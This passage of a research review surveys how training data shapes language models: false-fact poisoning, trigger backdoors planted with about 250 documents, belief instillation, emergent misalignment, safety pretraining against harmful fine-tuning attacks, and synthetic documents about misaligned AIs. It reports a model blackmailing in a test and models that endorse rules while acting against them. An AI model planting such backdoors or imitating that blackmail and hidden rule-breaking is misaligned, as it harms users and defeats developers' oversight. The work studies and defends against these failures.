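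| False share of the text about these facts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the 55 percent figure for the whole range from 50 percent upwards, but the detailed results support it only at 90 percent and above.

These percentages refer only to text about the tested facts, because the additional training contained nothing else. A corpus in which 10 percent of all text was false would be very different. The experiment shows how a model's answers depend on the mix of true and false statements about the same fact. When the two were equally common, most answers did not switch to the false version, perhaps because the models had already learned the truth.

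As the share of false text rose, false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the proportion of unclear answers changed little. The change often came suddenly after a long stretch of training with little effect. Early in training, models could also generate explanations supporting a false answer, such as that helium has four protons. With more training, these explanations broke down into repetition, so some of the change at high shares of false text may reflect general damage to the model. Scores on a commonsense reasoning test also fell sharply, much further than after similar training on true text.

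Scores on TruthfulQA stayed largely stable, so a developer who relied on that benchmark could fail to notice that a model had acquired false beliefs about matters the benchmark doesn't cover.

A 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* found a measurable effect from a much smaller proportion of false text. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of a model's training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. In a corpus the size of the one used to pretrain Olmo 3, this proportion would be about 59 million tokens, which could be a large part of what the model learns about a particular treatment.

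### A planted trigger is different from a false belief

An attacker may need even less text to plant a trigger, a phrase that makes the model behave abnormally whenever it appears in a prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

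The trigger experiment gave the model an unusual response to a particular phrase without changing what it treated as true elsewhere, so it does not show that 250 web pages can convince a large model that vaccines cause flu. The planted documents also had little competition, since ordinary text would rarely contain the phrase. A false claim about vaccines competes with many accurate statements, and both Churina and colleagues and Krestnikov found that the balance between true and false text mattered.

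Training data may contain almost nothing that contradicts a false claim about an obscure subject. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) call such subjects "data voids" in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* and warn that people who want to mislead can easily become the most authoritative source on them. In a data void, a few hundred documents might be enough to change a model's belief. Neither the trigger experiment nor *Layer of Truth* tested this, because the first planted no beliefs and the second used well-known facts.

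### Beliefs that the text never states

A model can also acquire a belief from text that never states it. According to Aaron Beck's psychological theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on this theory to investigate whether a model trained only on the immediate thoughts would also change in the other three ways.

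Researchers fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 340 reactions that reflected one of six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The situations were the same for every belief, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

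The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each question had six possible replies, one for each belief. On the parts of the questionnaire that the training did not cover, such as how to explain an event, the models chose the trained belief 16.7 percent of the time before training, and this rose by 14 to 24 percentage points across the ten models. Training on neutral reactions did not have the same effect, and a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies could not fully explain the increase. The training did not separate the beliefs perfectly, however, as models trained on the "unlovable" reactions moved more towards "worthless".

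The beliefs also affected how the models answered factual questions. In the main tests, on questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two versions got about the same number right, so the training had changed how readily the models gave answers but had little effect on what they knew.

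A filter that checks factual claims would remove little of such text, since a gloomy thought about a missed bus isn't a false statement about the world. When Wu and colleagues presented the reactions as the thoughts of a person called Sam, the effect was still about 75 to 80 percent as large. Mixing in reactions based on a different belief weakened the effect more than mixing in neutral ones did.

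Wu and colleagues trained each version of a model on a concentrated set of synthetic examples expressing a single belief. Ordinary web text expresses many conflicting attitudes, which would probably weaken the effect. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who use first-person examples to give an assistant a particular personality. They also found that the models expressed the trained belief largely regardless of the situation described, so the belief may work more like a general habit of response than a human belief does.

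### Training a model against what it knows

False text may affect a model's behavior even without changing its beliefs. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in a narrow area can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues later found the same effect with bad medical advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false but harmless text could also cause it.

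Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate version of the model on each. A mildly wrong answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extremely wrong one said it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Among the models trained on wrong maths answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the lowest level to over 60 percent at the highest. The models' general ability stayed largely intact.

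The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when writing freely, but in multiple-choice tests they still assigned more probability to the correct ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. The maths and trivia results alone are weak support for this, because the answers a model disbelieves most are also the strangest, and training on strange answers could affect its behaviour in other ways.

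A second experiment addressed this problem by keeping each false claim the same and changing how the training text presented it. The researchers chose 12 facts about current events that the model clearly believed, and generated two sets of answers asserting the opposite of each fact. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story about a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so only the questions and answers remained.

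The answers based on a coherent story produced less misalignment than the instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts, and the models trained on them generally believed the false claim more fully. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those that kept the most belief in the true fact were the most misaligned. This is better evidence than the first experiment that the conflict between knowledge and output causes misalignment, but it is not proof, because it rests on only 12 facts and a correlation.

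A consistent falsehood is therefore more likely than an unconvincing one to become a belief. The unconvincing one may still do damage by teaching the model to assert things it treats as false, even if its belief doesn't change.

Ordinary safety filters missed nearly all of the false text. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, when asked to look for harm, flagged at most 1.2 percent. Both flagged at least 76 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The model's internal activity as it processed the training text could distinguish false text from true text, but it couldn't predict which version of a falsehood would cause more misalignment.

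These experiments fine-tuned only Qwen and Gemma models, using question-and-answer data and small add-ons to the weights. They do not show whether false documents in a pretraining corpus, or synthetic documents that developers use to implant beliefs deliberately, would have a similar effect. The findings may also matter when a developer corrects a model, because a true new fact can conflict with something outdated that the model firmly believes. The team recommends testing whether a model believes an update as well as whether it can repeat it.

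### Which falsehoods can deletion address?

Deletion works best when a falsehood is rare, stands alone and is easy to check against a reliable source. In the following invented example, two subjects each have 1,000 statements in the corpus. The filter removes 90 percent of the false statements and, unrealistically, no true ones.

| Invented example | Rare falsehood | Widespread falsehood |
|---|---|---|
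| True statements | 990 | 100 |
| False statements before filtering | 10 | 900 |
| False statements after filtering | 1 | 90 |
| False share after filtering | 0.1% | 47% |

For the widespread falsehood, the same filter leaves nearly as many false statements as true ones. If the false statements all make the same claim, Krestnikov's results suggest that the training objective may do little to favor the true ones. The developer would need to use a much more accurate filter or add accurate text.

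Rare errors scattered across a well-covered subject are the easiest to delete, but deleting them may help the least, because models already tend to favour the truth over errors that follow no pattern. Deletion probably helps more in a data void, where removing a few misleading documents could remove most of the false evidence. However, those documents are hard to find because there are few reliable sources to compare them with. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest flagging subjects that mainly little-known websites discuss, and consulting local fact-checking organisations, but they don't report any tests of how well this works.

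Medicine has better reference material. Alber and colleagues checked what models wrote against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. A developer could try a similar check on training documents, but a web page may mislead by leaving something out or drawing a false conclusion from accurate facts.

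Coherent falsehoods are also harder to filter out. A filter that looks for contradictions with the rest of the corpus will catch an isolated error, but it may miss a conspiracy theory that thousands of pages repeat consistently. Removing repeated copies would at least make the theory less common. Deleting every mention would also remove the model's knowledge that people believe it, so it may be worth labelling or rewriting such text instead.

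Contested claims pose a different problem, because someone has to decide which version a filter should treat as false. Even for TruthfulQA, whose questions mostly have well-documented answers, an outside reviewer disagreed with 7 percent of a sample of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the reviewer's mistakes. Political questions often have no agreed reference answer, and Ferentinos and colleagues advise caution about intervening in them at all. A classifier trained on one group's judgements would apply them to the whole corpus, and high precision would mean only that the classifier agreed with that group.

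## Is it better to label or rewrite bad text than to delete it?

Deleting a document removes everything the model could have learned from it, including how to recognise similar text. Developers usually want this when the document is a protocol for enhancing a virus. But deleting insults, scams and vaccine myths can backfire, because users will bring these to the model anyway, and the model has to recognise them before it can refuse or correct them. A developer can instead label the bad text, or rewrite it so that the model learns something better from it.

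Experiments support labelling and rewriting bad text to improve how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, but not to remove dangerous knowledge. For false beliefs, fine-tuning has produced some promising results, and a more ambitious proposal for pretraining relies on a mathematical argument for its safety.

### Adding toxic text to make a model less toxic

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model needs to see toxic text to become easy to control. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, in amounts from 0 to 25 percent. Every version trained on the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it can't explain any differences between them.

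They expected this to help because of how networks represent concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions of internal activity, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so entanglement ranges from 0, when a concept shares its direction with no other concept, to 1, when it shares its direction completely with another. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, pushing a model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated concepts.

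The team tested this with steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. An automatic rater scored the outputs from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, which contains statements about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The team used loss on ordinary web text to measure how much steering damaged the model's general ability. At the same steering strength, this damage was greater in the models trained on 4chan, so the table pairs settings with similar losses.

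| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. With steering, it was much less toxic on ToxiGen than a clean model with a similar loss, but had no clear advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts. Li and colleagues trained their toxicity probes on ToxiGen text, so if the steering relied on those probes, it may work especially well on that test.

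Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan. The toxic text also helped when preference tuning replaced steering: the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen, and the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data scored 27.5. With supervised fine-tuning, the two scores differed by less than 2 points. In a jailbreak test on strongly steered models, attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the model trained with 4chan data, but this difference of 15 prompts out of 200 could be chance.

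For comparison, the team tried two labelling methods from 2023. These attach a toxicity score or a short description to each training text, and the user then asks for text with a non-toxic label. Labelling lowered the ToxiGen score to between 19 and 22, but barely changed the score on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Adding toxic text is risky for a developer who plans to release the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the steering, and the unsteered model is more toxic than one trained on clean text.

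The argument for keeping toxic text does not carry over to weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues want the model to have a clear concept of toxicity so that post-training has something to act on, but a developer worried about pathogens wants the model to lack the details. Deletion achieved that in EleutherAI's filtered models, which scored around chance on its cloze test and did not regain the knowledge after harmless fine-tuning. Refusal also does not always require knowledge of the subject. Rathi and Radford's model refused health questions more often after token removal had taken out most of its medical training text.

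### Safety Pretraining, step by step

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined deletion, rewriting and labelling in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They started with a corpus of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and prepared it in five steps:

1. **Scoring.** GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. The team then scored the full corpus with two cheaper classifiers and kept the higher of the two scores, which favours recall over precision. Classifiers of this kind can be overcautious. One that the team tried and rejected gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing possible self-harm and radiation exposure from the sun.
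2. **Rewriting.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 in styles ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.
3. **Refusals.** Text with a score of 4 or 5 became the basis for dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.
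4. **Moral education.** The Llama model turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, so that the lesson would not appear only in conversations.
5. **Tags.** In unsafe text, the team inserted a special marker at random positions, equal to about 5 percent of the text's length. It never put the marker in safe text, so the model learned to expect it only around harmful material.

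The tags also help when the model generates text. The system calculates how likely a tag is to come next after each of several possible continuations, which signals whether the text is becoming harmful. It discards the half where a tag is most likely and chooses the most natural of the rest.

After pretraining, every version went through the usual post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Almost no harmful requests then succeeded against any version. The team next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tried the harmful requests again. A business that fine-tunes a model for its own work might accidentally weaken its refusals in the same way.

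| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Deletion alone made the model slightly worse at refusing. Maini and colleagues think this is because it hadn't been trained on unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Of the four additions, tags lowered attack success the most and moral education the least, although they describe moral education as bringing the largest gain. The ranking might change if the team added the steps in a different order, since each result depends on what the training data already included.

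The tags had to be used from the start of training. When the team used them only in fine-tuning, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded after the maths training. The safer pretraining text also lowered the success rate of harmful prompts before any post-training, from 44 percent against the ordinary pretrained model to 11 percent against the safety-pretrained one.

Maini and colleagues report no loss on general benchmarks. The average score was 42.8 percent with unfiltered text and 42.9 percent with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. One aim of rewriting was to preserve facts that deletion would lose, but there is little sign that it did. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 35.2 to 34.6 percent with deletion alone and to 33.0 percent once the rewritten text was added. It is also unclear whether the model refused too often, because the paper's introduction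 mentions a modest loss of helpfulness but a later section reports none in a test on 300 harmless requests.

### What happened under deliberate attack

But in EleutherAI's attacks on these models, mentioned earlier, filtering gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. The fine-tuning attack used 3,900 harmful requests over 1,218 steps. The models held up fairly well against an algorithm that searches for text to trigger compliance, and against direct changes to their internal activity.

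The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless maths problems, so they tested whether refusals weaken by accident. EleutherAI trained the models specifically to comply. The tests suggest that safety pretraining can help an honest company that customises a model, but does much less to stop someone who wants to misuse one.

Circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's activity on dangerous subjects, protected these models well. EleutherAI also tried fine-tuning the models on answers that appeared to comply with harmful requests but gave wrong instructions, but this mostly failed.

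### Vaccinating a model against falsehoods

The case for keeping bad text in the training data also applies to false claims. In *Position Paper*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization", in which the developer fine-tunes a model on fact-checked falsehoods, each marked as false and paired with a correction. The name comes from a theory in psychology that seeing a weakened form of a misleading argument makes people more resistant to it.

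Raza and colleagues recommend that falsehoods make up 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, and that developers store them separately from ordinary training data so that nobody mistakes them for facts. The false claims should cover many subjects so that the model learns the patterns of misleading language, such as invented citations and questions based on a false claim.

They tested the idea on four open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. The training set combined 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. The false claims were 5 percent of the examples, though not necessarily of the tokens.

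On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1 to 52.5 percent. The share of 200 new false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8 to 76.0 percent, while scores on the general exam MMLU fell by half a point. In one of the models, Mistral 7B, larger doses brought diminishing returns:

| Falsehoods in the training data | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
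| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Some of the effect carried over to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84 percent of false health claims, 69 percent of false science claims and 62 percent of false political ones.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Raza and colleagues compared the immunized models with the original ones. A model fine-tuned only on the ordinary questions and answers would have been a better comparison, since the extra training alone might explain some of the gain. The rejection test also contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that an immunized model might refuse legitimate questions about vaccines and leave this for future work.

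### From rejecting a claim to acting safely

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that included both of the missing comparisons. The researchers gave AI assistants false notices, such as a demand for payment or a changed appointment, along with simulated tools for paying, sending messages and updating calendars. Each model first rated how credible a notice was and was then asked to act on it. Across five models, the assistants carried out the harmful action for 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. This suggests that a model may act on a false claim even if it rejects the claim when asked about it.

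The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on 249 false notices, paired with refusals, and 249 genuine ones, paired with the requested action. They trained a control version only on genuine notices. They tested all versions on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests.

| Requests the model acted on, after rating credibility | Before fine-tuning | Genuine notices only | Genuine and false notices |
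|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, real attacks | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, genuine requests | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, real attacks | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, genuine requests | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |

Training only on trustworthy examples made both models easier to fool, probably because acting was the right response in every example. Although this was fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the result fits with Maini and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on the safest text was worse at refusing. Adding false notices to the training data gave strong protection, though Gemma also began to turn down many genuine requests.

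The protection was weaker when the researchers did not ask for a credibility rating first. Without it, the fine-tuned Llama model acted on 70.9 percent of attacks and the Gemma model on 43.8 percent. Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that its improvement over the control might not be real. Training and testing used the same tools, so it is unclear whether the models would resist attacks as well with unfamiliar ones.

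The experiment supports immunization only indirectly. Kanaan and colleagues trained the models to refuse actions, whereas Raza and colleagues trained them to reject and correct claims. Half of the notices were false, far more than the recommended dose. Kanaan and colleagues also tried putting misleading examples and rebuttals into the prompt, which is closer to the psychological method, but this reduced harmful actions no more than a simple warning did.

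### Turning claims into facts about who made them

Immunization depends on someone deciding that each claim is false. LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a way to avoid that decision for most text. It calls the method contextualization, and Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, illustrate it with a claim by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. The claim can take two forms:

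- As a fact: The Sun revolves around the Earth.
- As something someone wrote: Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

The first sentence is false and the second is true. Training on the second teaches a model what Ptolemy thought without teaching it to repeat his view as its own.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that under this scheme, only direct measurements, the output of computer code and proven mathematics appear in the factual form. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record of who said something, where and when. A contested political claim can therefore stay in the corpus without anyone deciding whether it is true. Someone still has to decide what counts as a direct measurement, and a fraudulent laboratory result in the factual form could do more damage than a false forum post.

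### How the Predictor would learn from this text

LawZero wants to use contextualized text to train the Predictor, the central component of a system called Scientist AI. Given a statement, the Predictor would return the probability that it is true, such as 0.05 for rain in Montreal on a particular day. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Predictor's target as a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability to assign a statement after combining a starting estimate with all the evidence in the training data.

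On most subjects, the data would contain few statements in the factual form, so the Predictor would get little direct training in assessing them. To address this, a second component, the Explainer, proposes reasons for what appears in the data. When a record states that someone wrote a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor estimates how likely that is, and training adjusts its estimates based on how well they explain the data.

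In an invented example, the starting probability that flu vaccines cause flu is 10 percent. Suppose a certain forum user has a 30 percent chance of posting this claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. After seeing the post, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14.

The post barely changes the probability, because people would often write it whether or not the claim is true. Now suppose a trial finds no extra flu among vaccinated people, a result that has a 5 percent chance if the claim is true and a 90 percent chance if it is false. The same calculation lowers the claim's probability to 0.9 percent. A good measurement outweighs the post, even if no one labels the post as false.

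Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a web full of flat-Earth posts would therefore teach the Predictor about the people who write them, without necessarily making it believe the Earth is flat. But this depends on the Predictor learning that people copy one another's posts. If it treated ten posts like the one in the example as independent evidence, and had no trial to weigh against them, its estimate would rise from 10 percent to about 86 percent. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favour explanations that account for many sources at once, but they list this as an assumption. The assumption would be hardest to satisfy in a data void, where the corpus might contain no measurements.

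### What the safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate people or please its users could pick up hidden goals. They consider a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit, even after a safety check. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

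If all possible Predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, as they would occur before training. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is useful only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not measure them. They expect R to be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements of risk, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They expect C to be small because of a rule they call consequence invariance, under which training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Training under this rule does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, but it could still favour them by accident. They also assume that nobody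 has manipulated the training data or the starting probabilities.

The argument that the Predictor would be accurate also assumes that it can apply what it learns from measurements and proofs to subjects such as history, where the factual form is rare. Bengio and colleagues say this needs empirical testing. They also specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Converting a whole corpus would require correctly handling irony, anonymous posts and quotations within quotations.

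The evidence for Scientist AI therefore differs from the evidence for safety pretraining, which Maini and colleagues tested by comparing models trained on rewritten and original text. Fornasiere and colleagues describe Scientist AI as work in progress and say they are testing each component at increasing scales. The most direct test of whether the method reduces false beliefs would be to compare models trained on contextualized and ordinary versions of the same corpus.

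Contextualization would not remove dangerous knowledge. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might estimate a 55 percent chance that they would. Before releasing the answer, the system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withhold it if the risk is too high. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse. The knowledge would also remain in the weights, so anyone who obtained them could run the Predictor without the safety check.

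## Can added documents change what a model believes and how it behaves?

Deleting, labelling and rewriting all work on text already in the corpus. A developer can also have another model write new documents and mix them into the training data. Researchers have influenced how a model behaves by adding documents that describe AI systems behaving well. They have also made a model believe a chosen claim by adding documents that describe a world in which the claim is true.

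### Do models imitate the AIs in their training text?

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, from technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers to plots of *Terminator* films. After training a model on this text, developers tell it that it is an AI assistant. If the model predicts what an AI would do from the descriptions of AIs in its training text, it may behave badly because so many of those descriptions are of bad behaviour. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the developers' intentions.

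According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks its Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation.

Checking such an explanation requires training otherwise similar models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They compared an unfiltered model, which EleutherAI had pretrained for its own experiments, with three others:

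- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI.
- For the "misaligned AIs" model, the team added synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave to the unfiltered text.
- For the "aligned AIs" model, it added synthetic documents about AIs that face the same temptations and behave well.

In both of the last two, the synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the tokens.

The blocklist deleted any document that mentioned a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, an AI company, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also deleted documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word, such as "robot" and "kills". The team wanted it to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of misaligned AI while removing less than a tenth of the corpus, and it removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. This made the blocklist less precise, and one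 document it deleted was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published work about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated about 2,800 documents for each kind of action, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to test whether any effect carries over to new situations.

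| Misaligned answers | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Models chose the misaligned action 45 and 51 percent of the time, both close to the 50 percent expected from random answers, and adding stories of misaligned AIs made no difference on the textbook questions.

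Bad examples had a clearer effect when they came last. After midtraining, the team trained the unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Misaligned answers rose to 74 percent when the synthetic documents were about misaligned AIs and fell to 1 percent when they were about aligned AIs.

### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and a set of preference pairs, including some examples of safe behaviour. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs still performed best. The version that received those documents only at the end also scored 9 percent, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. A developer could therefore apply the method to a model it has already pretrained.

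The model trained throughout on stories of misaligned AIs unexpectedly ended up better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. The versions given these stories late in training stayed worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 to 43 percent.

Some of the method's advantage may come from a weak baseline. Two ordinary models of similar size, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, were trained without these documents and gave misaligned answers to the same prompt only 8 and 13 percent of the time. The method also slightly lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks, from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent, though part of the drop could be chance because the team trained each version only once.

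The added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became misaligned even on unrelated questions, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs and then on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. In a later project, Young and others at Geodesic Research, the group behind the original experiment, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special "quarantine" mode but are otherwise aligned. Young reports that this can limit where misalignment spreads.

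The team also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These reduced misaligned answers much less than the targeted documents did, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things, or because the targeted documents resembled the test.

### Do better answers mean better conduct?

A model can choose the right option in a quiz without behaving well in practice. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time, and when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that action 99 percent of the time. A capable model clearly recognises which answer developers want. They accept that their questions are simplistic, but say their own models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

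OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) ran such tests on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, leaving out safety training so it would not obscure the documents' effect.

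On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In realistic conversations, there was little consistent difference between the two kinds of document. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents, so text about alignment may help by making the subject more prominent. In tests where the models acted with some independence, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt them to cheat, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

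Anthropic reports more success with documents about its constitution for Claude, combined with stories of AIs behaving admirably. These improved behaviour even on tests very unlike the training text. Training designed around one kind of misbehaviour reduced that misbehaviour on a test for it, but did not improve separate measures of alignment. Tice and colleagues' results may therefore be due in large part to the similarity between their documents and their questions. The textbook questions only partly address this concern, because they pose the same sort of dilemma in the same format.

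Later training can also easily override added documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice.

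When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 percent) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the rules about as strongly as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

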